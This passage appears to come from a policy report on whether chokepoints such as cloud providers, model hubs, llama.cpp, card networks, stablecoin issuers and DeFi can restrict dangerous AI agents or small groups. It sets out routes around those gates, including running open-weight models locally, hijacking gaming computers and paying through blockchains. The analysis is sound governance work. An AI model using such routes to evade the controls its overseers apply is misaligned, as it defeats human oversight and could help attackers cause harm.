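| Operations (6 × parameters × tokens) | unknown | about 2.6 × 10²² | about 4.8 × 10²³ |

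Covenant-72B falls within the range that Epoch AI gave in December 2025 for the largest models trained over the internet, which had used about a thousandth of the computing power of frontier models at the time. The computing power used for internet training was growing about 20-fold a year, and for frontier training about fivefold, so the gap would close in five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather that much hardware. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, finds promising results mainly for models of a few billion parameters and notes that the projects seldom report their total training costs.

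Whether a decentralized network can reach a fixed level of capability, though, depends on how much computation it can perform, not on how far it trails the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, once reached a speed at which 100 days of training would come to about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly the scale of GPT-4. A network of that size would not threaten the leading companies, but it could reproduce whatever dangerous skills their models had a few generations earlier. For now, downloading an already published model is far easier.

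### How far one open route gets an attacker

A determined actor needs only one open route, but every step of that route has to be open. Suppose a small group wants a pathogen's DNA. It plans the work with an open-weight model on its own computer, so no cloud provider sees the plan, and it pays from a wallet that no bank controls. It still cannot get the DNA if every vendor able to make it screens orders.

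The strong version therefore requires a bypass at every stage of every dangerous action. Open-weight models provide one for planning, and blockchains may provide one for payment, but neither changes who makes reagents. The strong version is most nearly true for actions that take place entirely in software. To break into a company's servers, an agent needs a model, a machine and an internet connection. Once its owner has these, the main obstacle left may be the company's own security.

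Most of the disagreement is about small groups and lone agents, because an ordinary firm has little reason to avoid checks and a state can build its own supply. For small groups and lone agents, the weak version of the case is well supported, since it requires only that some people can assemble a complete route around the chokepoints for some actions. For software attacks, a downloaded model is a large part of that route.

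### Whether decentralized systems concentrate again

Defenders of chokepoints generally reply that decentralized systems tend to develop new centres. Email did, and Denton expects decentralized finance to do the same. Nakamoto's paper described a system that would in effect give each processor one vote, but Epoch AI now values the infrastructure behind Bitcoin at about $30 billion, and a home computer has no realistic chance of competing.

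Covenant-72B is a useful case because its developers, Lidin and colleagues, set out to do without gatekeepers. At least 70 participants contributed during the training run, and none needed approval to join. Yet the developers expected each participant to have at least eight B200 data-centre chips. A validator scored everyone's work and chose which changes to include, from at most 20 contributors per round. Participants exchanged their changes through storage run by Cloudflare, a large internet company. Cloudflare could presumably have halted the run, at least until the developers switched storage providers.

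The run also depended on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for contributing to AI projects. Covenant AI, the company behind the model, left Bittensor in April 2026. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, alleged that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves still controls the network and had cut off payments to Covenant's projects. Steeves responded indirectly, without addressing the claims. If Dare is right, one person could cut off a project on a network that supposedly had no operator.

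These examples count against the strong version but much less against the weak one, because people can use a centre for convenience without depending on it. Suppose a hub carries 95% of a network's traffic and refuses 1,000 users. If 950 give up and 50 set up their own connection, the network has concentrated again and the hub is an effective gate for most people. But the 50 who got through may be exactly the ones the gate was meant to stop, and the hub's market share would look the same whether they succeeded or failed.

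Better evidence would come from what happens after a hub refuses someone. Dare says that Covenant will continue its work elsewhere. If Covenant trains a model of similar size on another network within a few months, Bittensor was replaceable. If it cannot attract contributors without Bittensor's payments, the network was a real chokepoint for that kind of training. The reply would gain support if large future runs still needed data-centre chips, a single validator and commercial storage. A run several times the size of *Agora*, using only home machines and none run by an operator, would count heavily against it.

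## Cloud providers and models that run on local machines

People who run AI agents can rent computing power from a cloud provider or run a local model on their own hardware. A refusal by one provider therefore stops an agent only if the other providers refuse it too and a local model isn't good enough for the job.

### How much of the market three companies hold

Synergy Research Group estimates that customers spent $167.7 billion on cloud infrastructure services in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier (TelecomTV, *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3*, 2026). Amazon Web Services (AWS) received 26% of that spending, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, for a total of 61%. Other providers received the remaining 39%, about $65 billion for the quarter, which would be the residual supply if only those three companies applied a gate.

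Their combined share has barely changed in three years. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) shows it rising from 61% in the third quarter of 2023 to 63% two years later. It was still 63% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that’s accelerating* (2026). The second-quarter shares in Synergy's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026) also add up to 63%. The drop to 61% is therefore recent, and some of it may come from rounding, because Synergy publishes each company's share as a whole number.

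| Quarter | Total spending | Share of AWS, Microsoft and Google | Spending with all other providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2023 | $68 billion | 61% | about $27 billion |
| Q3 2025 | $107 billion | 63% | about $40 billion |
| Q1 2026 | $129 billion | 63% | about $48 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $143 billion | 63% | about $53 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $168 billion | 61% | about $65 billion |

For someone who needs a fixed amount of computing power, the last column matters more than the shares. The three companies hold the same share as in 2023, but the providers outside the top three now sell about two and a half times as much as they did then. A lone agent renting a server at $20 an hour would spend about $44,000 a quarter, less than a millionth of those providers' sales. A developer who wanted $5 billion of computing power a quarter would need nearly 8% of their sales and would have trouble buying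 it without being noticed.

These figures cover much more than AI, including rented servers, software platforms and private clouds hosted for one customer. TelecomTV reports that AI services make up about a third of the market. If AI were also a third of the other providers' sales, they would sell about $22 billion of AI services a quarter. The amount could well be higher, since many of the fastest-growing firms outside the top three specialise in AI. Synergy also finds that the top three have a larger share of public cloud, where many customers share a provider's machines, with 67% in the second quarter.

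*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) also lists the smaller providers. Oracle and Alibaba have 4% each, SpaceX has 3%, three companies have 2% each, and a dozen have about 1% each. With the three largest providers included, the HHI is about 1,360, half that of the hypothetical Market A. Those three dominate the cloud, but a customer they turn away could go to many other providers.

### New entrants

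Some of these cloud providers hardly existed three years ago. CoreWeave is the best known of the neoclouds, companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Its quarterly revenue grew from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in the two years to the end of 2025, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. Its 2% market share in the third quarter of 2026 would be worth about $3.4 billion. SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI earlier in the year, started selling cloud services in 2026 and is already in the top ten. Anthropic is also in the top ten, with 2%, and OpenAI has about 1%.

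AI laboratories and neoclouds affect chokepoints differently. A laboratory sells access to its own model under its own rules, so a customer whom Amazon has refused still needs another company's permission. If the laboratory rents its servers from Amazon, it doesn't give the customer an independent route. A neocloud rents out chips on which the customer can run any open-weight model, and if it owns its data centres, it provides a route independent of the three largest cloud providers.

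Other companies run open-weight models for their customers and charge by use. Epoch AI, for example, tested Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, on servers run by Fireworks, and an earlier Kimi model on servers run by Together. A customer refused by one host may be able to get the same model from another without buying hardware. The customer would not have this option with a closed model if its owner had told every host to refuse them.

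The speed of entry is evidence against part of the case for consolidation. Farrell and Newman expect hubs to last because a rival must persuade many users to move together. That reasoning fits SWIFT better than rented chips, since someone can copy a model from one provider's servers to another's without anyone else moving. Large providers still benefit from economies of scale and from customers who have built their software around one provider's tools, but neither advantage prevented SpaceX from entering.

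John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and says "there will be consolidation". He may be right, but consolidation would strengthen access controls only if the remaining providers applied them. If fifteen neoclouds shrank to five, a customer refused elsewhere could still try each of the five.

A law that bound every provider would do more than mergers, as in the hypothetical Market B, though providers would also have to recognise which customers to refuse. Jurisdiction is the bigger difficulty, because an American rule on checking customers would not bind Chinese companies in China. Alibaba has 4% of the market, and Baidu, China Mobile, China Telecom, China Unicom, Huawei and Tencent have roughly 1% each. Together they have about a tenth of the market, or $17 billion a quarter. That tenth could be enough for a small group if a Chinese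 company would serve it and China had no similar rule.

### How far open-weight models lag

Anyone who cannot rent a closed model, or does not want its owner to monitor how they use it, can download an open-weight one. One drawback is that open-weight models are less capable. Epoch AI estimates that they lag behind closed models by about four months.

Epoch AI scores models on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. To measure how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models, it took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag is the time between those two dates, averaged over all the days.

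The estimate depends on what "not significantly better" means. Index scores are uncertain, so the researchers recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. When they instead required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it was released on 20 April 2026. That put it between two older closed models, GPT-5 (150.0), released about eight months earlier in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released about five months earlier in November 2025. But the uncertainty around each score is several points wide, so Epoch AI's more lenient test can treat Kimi K2.6 as level with a somewhat newer model.

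Four months probably understates the lag for two other reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder at raising scores on public ones. Laboratories also keep some of their most capable models to themselves, and the index omits models without enough public results. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the lag has not been shrinking.

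None of this measures a particular dangerous skill. An open-weight model that is four months behind on the index could be much further behind, or hardly behind at all, at breaking into a company's network. A government that wants to know how long it has to prepare for a particular attack would need to test open-weight models on that attack.

The lag also depends on a few companies choosing to publish their models. Moonshot and Z.ai, both Chinese, released several of the strongest open-weight models of early 2026. Alibaba has published many models too, but Epoch AI lists its Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through a hosted service. If the leading publishers all began to limit their new models to hosted services, new abilities would take longer to reach people who want to avoid a provider. Models already published would stay available, so this kind of consolidation could slow the growth of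 local use as a way around providers but not end it.

### What fits on one graphics card

A published model lets a small group bypass a chokepoint only if the group can run it. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models able to run on a single gaming graphics card matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. The estimate was based on Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes of memory and cost under $2,500.

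Memory is the main constraint. A common way to save space is to round each of a model's parameters to four bits, or half a byte, which loses some accuracy. A model with 40 billion parameters then takes up about 20 gigabytes and fits on the 32-gigabyte card. One with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes, so it would need sixteen cards for its parameters alone. At $2,500 each, those cards would cost $40,000, not including the computers to hold them.

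Epoch AI's calculation adds what else has to fit in memory:

memory = parameters × 0.54 bytes + cache + overhead

Each parameter takes slightly more than half a byte in practice (0.54 bytes), so a trillion parameters would need seventeen cards rather than sixteen. The cache, which stores the model's intermediate results for the text it has already processed, needs about 7 gigabytes for 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Overhead takes about 2 gigabytes more, which leaves about 23 gigabytes of the card for parameters, enough for roughly 40 billion.

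Epoch AI compared the best small open models with the leading models on four measures. It fitted a straight line to each group's scores over time and calculated the average lag between the lines. The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests, and 7.3 and 7.4 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning. It was 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for one.

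Epoch AI warns that the lag may be somewhat longer in real use, because small models are more likely than large ones to be tuned to particular benchmarks. Its assumption about the cache is also optimistic for agents, which reread long records of what they have done. At 20,000 tokens, the cache needs about 16 gigabytes. By the same formula, this reduces the largest model that fits on the card from about 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion, although developers can shrink the cache. A small model's performance in a short test may therefore be a poor guide to what an agent can do on the same card over a long task.

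The data are also more than a year old. Small models were gaining 125 points a year on LM Arena and the leading models 80, so the lag may have shortened since. Hardware prices may have had the opposite effect. Lee, Li and Widder (2026) note in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* that a graphics card powerful enough for this work cost upwards of $1,599 in 2023 and now costs closer to $3,399. Better small models make local use more attractive, but when chips are scarce, a given level of ability may not get cheaper every year.

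People who accept slower output can also use fewer graphics cards by running a model from a computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper than a graphics card's but much slower. To produce each token, the processor must read the parameters it uses from memory, which often takes longer than the calculations. If the memory delivers 100 gigabytes a second, a 20-gigabyte model can produce at most five tokens a second.

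Some large models are faster than their size suggests because they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion for each token. At four bits per parameter, it needs about 118 gigabytes of memory but reads 11 gigabytes per token, so the same computer could produce up to nine tokens a second. At that speed, a million tokens would take about 31 hours. Epoch AI's estimate leaves out models that don't fit entirely on the card, and its researchers think including them would shorten the lag modestly.

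### One agent and a thousand

Many people can therefore run one capable agent at home, but running a thousand is much harder. Agents that use the same model on the same machines can share one copy of its parameters, but each needs its own cache. By Epoch AI's figures, a thousand agents that each keep 20,000 tokens in memory would need about 16,000 gigabytes for their caches, or roughly 500 cards. At $2,500 each, those would cost about $1.25 million. More efficient caches or letting agents take turns would reduce the number of cards, but the owner would still need hardware on the scale of a small data centre.

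The cloud is also cheaper per token for a customer who uses it heavily. A data centre can read a model's parameters once and use them for many customers' requests at once, while a desktop that serves one agent reads them again for every token. An ordinary firm with thousands of agents therefore has good reason to stay with a provider, which can keep records and limit what the agents do, though a state can build its own data centres instead.

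The number of agents a small group needs depends on the harm it intends. Sending a fraudulent message to every household in a country takes many agents or a lot of time, and a gate at the cloud providers would raise the cost. Planning a single theft, or searching one company's software for a flaw, may take only one agent working for a week. The gate would barely affect that agent if an open-weight model were good enough for the task.

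A group could also hijack other people's computers, as spammers do. A gaming computer with a good graphics card could run a small model. A thousand such machines would have different owners and no common provider that could refuse the group service. They would be less reliable than a data centre, since owners might notice their computers running hot or their games slowing down. Each machine could also run only a model that fits on its own card.

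### Who makes local models run

Running a model on a local machine requires software that loads the model's parameters and carries out the calculations on that machine's processor. Much of this software for home computers comes from one open-source project, llama.cpp, which popular programs such as Ollama and LM Studio rely on.

Georgi Gerganov started llama.cpp in March 2023 to run Meta's LLaMA models on the processors and memory that most people already owned. Meta's own code was written for expensive Nvidia cards. Rounding the parameters to four bits let a 7-billion-parameter model fit in an ordinary computer's memory. Gerganov described his aim as bringing ideas from the cloud to users' own devices.

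Lee and colleagues collected the 7,681 contributions that the project's maintainers accepted between March 2023 and March 2026, sorted them by the part of the software they changed, and traced the contributors' employers. As the project grew, the share of contributions from individuals unaffiliated with a company fell from about 65% in the earliest quarters to about 30% by 2026. Companies and the project's core team made up the difference.

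Chip companies were especially active. By March 2026 the software supported 17 kinds of hardware, including chips from Apple, Intel, Huawei, Qualcomm and AMD. Nvidia's engineers wrote little of the code for Nvidia's own system, CUDA, but by 2026 they made about half of the contributions to Vulkan, a shared system meant to work on any company's chips. One of them added support for a feature that only Nvidia's hardware has. Lee and colleagues read this as a way for Nvidia to steer an open alternative towards its own products.

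In February 2026 Gerganov and the core team became employees of Hugging Face, which runs the main website for downloading open-weight models. Their code kept its open licence. llama.cpp could already download models directly from Hugging Face and convert them into its own file format. Lee and colleagues conclude that Hugging Face is approaching what the sociologist Michel Callon called an "obligatory passage point", because it now influences how people find, convert and run models.

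The study measures accepted contributions, which may be large or trivial and don't show how many people use the software. Some of the contributors' employers are also guesses, because many people on GitHub, where the project is hosted, don't name one. The change is probably too large for these problems to explain. It is harder to tell whether the change gives Hugging Face any power over someone who wants to run a forbidden model.

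### Whether a download hub can refuse anyone

A download hub controls the files on its servers. It can remove a model, ask users to identify themselves before downloading it, or close an account. But someone who already has a model no longer needs the hub. They can run it without an internet connection and copy it to a friend's drive.

Suppose 100,000 people download a model before the hub removes it, and 99.9% of them delete their copies when asked. The remaining 100 people can each make any number of new copies. Suppliers that escape a restriction usually need time to expand because they must build or hire something, but a person can copy a 20-gigabyte file in minutes.

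The software is even harder to withdraw. Under llama.cpp's licence, anyone may copy the code, change it and publish their own version. Even if Hugging Face stopped all work on the project, every existing version would still run the models it already supports.

New models give the maintainers more influence, because an unfamiliar design may not run until someone writes code for it. Lee and colleagues found that half of the model families in llama.cpp needed no more than five accepted contributions, and none needed more than 32. The project's core team wrote about a third of this code, people with no known employer wrote almost as much, and the companies that made the models wrote only 6.7%. If the core team refused to support a dangerous model, a few capable programmers could probably do the work in a separate version. Refusing to support a new kind of chip would cause a longer delay, because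 that work took a median of 40 contributions and nearly 800 in the largest case.

A model hub has its best chance to control access to a model before anyone can download it. It could test a new model for dangerous capabilities and refuse to publish it, or publish it only to people who identify themselves. This would help with a careless developer who accepted the refusal, but a determined one could put the file on its own website or a file-sharing network. Lee and colleagues cite Gorwa and Veale, who argue that model hubs could serve as points of access for regulators, and that outside analysts could help the hubs do so fairly. Download records might also help an investigator, but only with people who got the model from the hub through an account traceable to them.

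Hugging Face's position has depended partly on its neutrality. Google, Amazon, Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Qualcomm and IBM invested in the same 2023 funding round, and the company reportedly turned down a later $500 million offer from Nvidia so that no single investor could dominate it. But on 3 September 2026 Nvidia confirmed it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to keep it open, The Next Web reported.

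Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would put the main hub for open-weight models and the core llama.cpp team under the leading designer of AI chips. Governments would then have one American company to regulate instead of two. Nvidia has little commercial reason to restrict downloads, since people who run models at home need chips. It has more reason to make Hugging Face and llama.cpp work best with its own hardware, which would hurt AMD's sales much more than it would hinder attackers.

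If AMD, Intel or the Chinese developers stopped trusting the hub, they could publish their models elsewhere, and people could then download new models from several places. If they stay, Nvidia will be able to set the rules for how most people first download a new model. Either way, Nvidia gains no means of stopping people from using a model they have already downloaded.

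## Payment networks and decentralized finance

A group that runs an open-weight model on its own computer has no cloud provider watching it, but it may still need to buy things. A card payment passes through at least four companies that can refuse it, while some blockchain payments pass through no company that can reliably stop them.

### Who can refuse a card payment

When an agent orders a $40 software licence with its owner's card, the seller's website sends the card details to a payment processor such as Stripe. The processor forwards them to the acquiring bank, which accepts card payments for the seller. The acquiring bank sends a request through the card network, usually Visa or Mastercard, to the issuing bank, which gave the owner the card. The issuing bank checks the account, looks for signs of fraud and approves or declines the payment within seconds, but the money is transferred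 later.

Any of the four companies involved in a card payment can refuse to handle it. The processor can close the seller's account, and the acquiring bank can stop handling the seller's payments. The network can decline a transaction or penalise a bank that breaks its rules. The issuing bank can decline the charge or cancel the card. The issuing bank has checked the cardholder's identity, while the processor and the acquiring bank have checked the seller's. In most purchases, none of the four sees much more than the amount, the seller's name and its type of business.

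The networks are the tightest chokepoint in card payments. Visa has nearly 14,500 financial institutions as clients, so a person turned away by one bank can apply to another, but there are few networks to choose from. In its 2024 antitrust complaint against Visa, the US Justice Department said that more than 60% of American debit transactions ran on Visa's network and less than 25% on Mastercard's. The European Central Bank reported in 2025 that international networks, mainly Visa and Mastercard, had carried 61% of the euro area's card payments in 2022. Thirteen of the twenty euro countries had no card network of their own. China has its own network, UnionPay, so Visa and Mastercard have much less power over domestic purchases there.

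Mastercard also keeps a shared list of sellers that acquiring banks have dropped, and it requires banks to check the list before they accept a new seller. This gives thousands of separate banks some of the advantage of a concentrated market, because a seller that one bank has dropped cannot apply to another without that bank finding out.

### How the networks identify agents

An agent that has its owner's card number can normally spend up to the card's limit, and its purchases look like the owner's to the bank. Visa and Mastercard have built schemes that identify the agent and set a lower limit.

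Visa issues a token, a substitute for the card number, that works only for one agent. The cardholder approves the agent's instructions, such as to buy a pair of shoes for no more than $100, with a passkey, a cryptographic key stored on their phone or computer. When the agent tries to pay, the network compares the purchase with the instruction, according to Visa's *Security and Trust*. Companies that build agents must be approved before they can use the system with real cards. The Trusted Agent Protocol, a related standard that Visa introduced in October 2025, helps sellers distinguish verified agents from malicious bots.

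Mastercard's scheme, Agent Pay, is similar. Its Agentic Tokens carry the permissions and limits the cardholder has set, according to Mastercard's *Agentic Commerce*. Mastercard states that "only registered agents can transact". In June 2026, the company added Agent Pay for Machines, for payments that can be worth only a fraction of a cent (Mastercard, 2026). The owner sets a budget in advance, and the agent pays sellers with digital vouchers. According to Mastercard's *Agent Pay for Machines*, sellers later add up their vouchers, submit them together and receive their money in ordinary currency or stablecoins.

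These schemes are real products in the early stages of rollout. Visa started pilots in Europe and Asia-Pacific in early 2026 and was still preparing for Latin America when The Defiant's *Visa rolls out AI agent shopping infrastructure globally* appeared. Mastercard planned to open Agent Pay to all its US cardholders by the 2025 holidays, according to PaymentsJournal's *Mastercard upgrades agentic commerce platform ahead of the holidays*. More than 30 companies had signed up to support the machine version when it launched.

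For an ordinary firm, these schemes offer most of what Denton wants from financial controls on agents. A faulty agent with a $100 limit can waste at most $100, and the firm can see from the records which agent spent it. The schemes are much less useful for recognising dangerous purchases, since a reagent can cost the same $80 as a pair of shoes. Mastercard's statement about registered agents applies only inside its scheme. Software that fills in a web form with an ordinary card number may look like a person, although the bank still knows whose card it is.

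### Steam and itch.io

Card networks can affect what people can buy without looking at individual purchases. In July 2025 an Australian campaign group, Collective Shout, published an open letter asking payment companies to stop processing payments for games that depict rape, incest and child abuse. Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, removed many sexually explicit games that month. Its owner, Valve, added a rule against content that might break the standards of its payment processors, their banks or the card networks.

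A smaller shop, itch.io, went further and hid all its adult games from search, including many unrelated to the campaign's complaints, while it reviewed them. It explained that losing the ability to take payments would hurt every developer who sold there.

Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and that it allows all lawful purchases. Valve replied that Mastercard had spoken to the processors and acquiring banks, which had then spoken to Valve. According to Valve, the processors rejected its policy of selling any legal game and cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that could damage the company's reputation. Both accounts can be true. A network doesn't need to name a game if it writes a broad rule and penalises banks for breaking it, because each company down the line then has a reason to be stricter than the last.

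The case is good evidence of how far payment firms can reach. Campaigners started it, not officials as in Operation Choke Point, and within weeks two shops had changed what they sold worldwide. It also shows how imprecise this power is, because Itch.io couldn't examine thousands of games quickly and hid harmless ones along with the rest. About a week later it restored free adult games to its search results, since no payment company handles a free download. Control over payments can therefore limit sales of dangerous software, but people can still easily distribute it for free.

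### A payment without a company in the middle

On a blockchain, a payer doesn't need an account with anyone. The payer's software creates a private key and a matching address, which works like an account number. To pay, it signs a message such as "send 1 ether to this address" with the private key and sends it to the network. Every 12 seconds, the network on Ethereum, the largest blockchain for decentralized finance, chooses a participant called a validator to add a new block of transactions. The other validators check the signatures and balances. They don't know who the payer is, and their software doesn't require them to find out.

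On Ethereum, as on Bitcoin, one participant's refusal only delays a payment, but many Ethereum validators once refused at the same time. The tracker MEV Watch found that at the peak in November 2022, 79% of new Ethereum blocks came through services that screened out addresses under US sanctions. If each block excludes a payment with probability c, the payment waits 1/(1 − c) blocks on average. At 79%, the average wait is about 4.8 blocks, or 57 seconds. At 99%, it would have been 20 minutes. Blocking the payment entirely would have required nearly every validator to refuse it, or a majority to reject any block that contained it, whereas the issuing bank can block a card payment on its own.

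Ethereum also stores programs, known as smart contracts, and runs them whenever someone sends a valid instruction. One such program might swap one token for another at a price set by a formula. Some developers keep an administrator's key that lets them pause or replace the program, and a court can order them to use it. Other developers give up the key, which leaves the program with no operator who can change it or turn it off. It keeps running even if the company that wrote it closes.

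### Where operators return

Most people who use decentralized finance still depend on companies at some point. Aramonte, Huang and Schrimpf gave the standard explanation in *DeFi Risks and the Decentralisation Illusion* (2021), written for the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. They argued that no program can anticipate every situation, just as no contract can, so someone has to fix bugs and change interest rates. On many lending and trading platforms, holders of governance tokens vote on such matters, and the developers and early investors often hold much of the supply. They concluded that some centralisation is inevitable, which gives regulators people to deal with.

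The argument is stronger for complicated services than for simple ones. A lending platform needs people to make decisions as markets change, while a program that only passes tokens between addresses may not need anyone.

Stablecoins are the clearest case of a company controlling something on a blockchain. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, wrote the program that records who owns it. Before every transfer on the blockchain, the program checks a list of blocked addresses, and Circle can add addresses to that list. This check is a rare example of complete mediation (the property gates need for their guarantees to hold) outside one company's own software.

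Circle and its larger rival Tether have both used this power. AMLBot, a company that traces blockchain payments, counted the freezes on Ethereum and Tron, another blockchain, from 2023 to 2025:

| | Addresses blocked | Value frozen | Average per address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tether (USDT) | 7,268 | about $3.3 billion | about $450,000 |
| Circle (USDC) | 372 | about $109 million | about $290,000 |

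Tether and Circle have the same technical ability, so most of the difference between them comes from policy. Tether often acts when police ask, whereas Circle usually waits for a court order or a sanctions listing.

The GENIUS Act, which the United States passed in July 2025, requires issuers of dollar stablecoins to be able to carry out lawful orders to seize, freeze or destroy tokens, or to prevent their transfer. It also subjects issuers to anti-money-laundering laws. Platforms may offer a foreign issuer's tokens to Americans only if the issuer can comply with such orders too. The main provisions take effect by January 2027. An order must identify the tokens or accounts it covers, so somebody has to find the address first. The Act is therefore much more useful for taking money from known criminals than for stopping a stranger's first payment.

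Denton relies on exchanges, which are the usual way to turn ordinary money into tokens and back. Regulators can require a domestic exchange to identify its customers and can cut off a foreign one. On 6 November 2026 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) prohibited American financial institutions from transferring funds to or from MEXC Global, an exchange based in the Seychelles. FinCEN said the exchange had handled at least $16.7 billion in transactions linked to cybercrime, sanctions evasion and other illegal dealings, according to Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026).

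The order will make MEXC much less useful to anyone who needs dollars, but it came late. By FinCEN's account, the transactions began in May 2021 and went on for five years. FinCEN also said MEXC had dealt with Garantex, a sanctioned Russian exchange, and with its successor, Grinex. If customers can move to a successor when an exchange closes, regulators have to keep finding the new one. Even so, each replacement must persuade banks or traders somewhere to accept it, which is harder than launching a website.

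Websites and hosting companies are weaker chokepoints. Most people reach a smart contract through its developer's website, and Uniswap Labs, the company behind a popular trading program, removed about a hundred tokens from its site in 2021. The tokens remained available through the program itself. In November 2022 the German hosting company Hetzner blocked servers that ran Solana, another blockchain, which took around a fifth of the network's voting power offline. Solana needs two-thirds of its voting power to confirm transactions, so it kept running while the operators of the blocked servers moved to other hosts. A company hosting 40% of the voting power might have been able to stop the network, at least for a while.

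### Ordering a program to stop

Tornado Cash is the best test so far of what a government can do about a program with no operator. It is a mixer, which lets people deposit tokens into a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a different address. To withdraw, they prove cryptographically that they made one of the deposits without revealing which one. In 2020 its developers gave up the keys to the main pools, so nobody could alter or close them.

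In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash, making it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it, including money stolen by Lazarus Group, a hacking team that works for North Korea. Circle froze the USDC at the listed addresses, the code-hosting site GitHub removed the project, and the main companies that connect apps to Ethereum blocked requests to it. Use of the mixer dropped sharply, but its pools continued to accept deposits and pay out withdrawals.

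Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, funded a lawsuit by six Tornado Cash users against the Treasury over its sanctions on the mixer. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in the users' favour. The sanctions law lets the government block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The court held that an unchangeable smart contract is not property, because nobody can own it or keep others from using it. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025. It later told Congress that mixers can legitimately serve financial privacy (Asianet Newsable, *The Tornado Cash Trial Is Not Over Yet*).

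Dutch and U.S. prosecutors also charged the program's developers. In 2024, a Dutch court sentenced one of them, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering. U.S. prosecutors charged his colleague Roman Storm with conspiring to help criminals hide over $1 billion, run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, and keep operating Tornado Cash after the sanctions, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*. In August 2025, a jury convicted Storm of the licensing charge but could not agree on the other two.

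Storm asked the judge to acquit him, arguing that the evidence was legally insufficient and the case would criminalise publishing software. She did not reach a decision at a hearing in April 2026, so the conviction still stood at that point. Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reports that prosecutors wanted to retry the two unresolved charges in October 2026.

Both sides at the hearing also disagreed about a cloud service that Tornado Cash had paid for access to Ethereum. Prosecutors argued that the trial could be held in New York because the service used a bank in Manhattan. Storm's lawyers answered that paying for the service could not count as aiding a crime. Although the program ran by itself, its developers maintained a website, had investors and paid suppliers, all of which a government could reach.

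Bitcoin Fog, an older mixer, was easier to deal with because a person ran it, and a government that arrests the operator of such a service can also shut it down. The federal appeals court in Washington has upheld the conviction of Bitcoin Fog's operator, Roman Sterlingov, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. Convicting Storm punishes him and may deter other developers, but it does not affect the pools.

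The sanctions on Tornado Cash worked only as far as companies and users obeyed them, because no order could change the program. They were therefore effective against ordinary users but much less so against North Korea, which was already breaking American law. The Fifth Circuit's ruling was about the wording of one statute, and Congress could write a broader one. That would bring back the pressure on companies and users, but Tornado Cash's pools would keep running.

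### How much agents actually pay

If agents were already moving large sums through programs like these, card networks' control over access would matter less. The best evidence on this comes from x402, a protocol that Coinbase developed to let software make payments on the web. An agent requests data, and the seller's server returns a price. The agent then resends the request with a signed authorisation to pay. A company called a facilitator checks the signature, submits the payment to a blockchain and covers the network's fee.

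The protocol suits very small purchases, for which card fees often exceed the price of the goods. The analytics company Chainalysis counted 138 million x402 payments on one blockchain, Base, over 87% of them for ten cents or less, according to wallstreetONLINE's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab*. But payments of at least $1 make up 95% of the value, according to TFTC, a site focused on Bitcoin, which also cites Chainalysis.

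Most of this activity probably does not come from agents. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026), of the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs, traced 198.9 million payments made through known facilitators since May 2025. They totaled $52.7 million, an average of about 26 cents. After Hodge removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, the remaining $25.6 million looked like real trade.

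An agent and a simple script leave the same record, so Hodge used two tests to set a range. The lenient test counted payers whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in amount. The strict test also required payers to stay active for months and either appear in a public register of agents or pay more than one seller. Of the total trade, 0.6% (about $150,000) passed the strict test and 7.5% (about $1.9 million) passed the lenient one. Hodge estimates that agents move roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month. The tests may miss agents that buy the same thing repeatedly, but the true figure would have to be thousands of times higher to matter to a card network.

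Other published totals are much larger. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counts every payment of the same technical form on five blockchains, whereas Hodge counts only those made through known facilitators. Nearly all of the $2.6 billion passed through one bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains. Bitquery estimates the agents' share at about the price of a used car, which is close to Hodge's figure.

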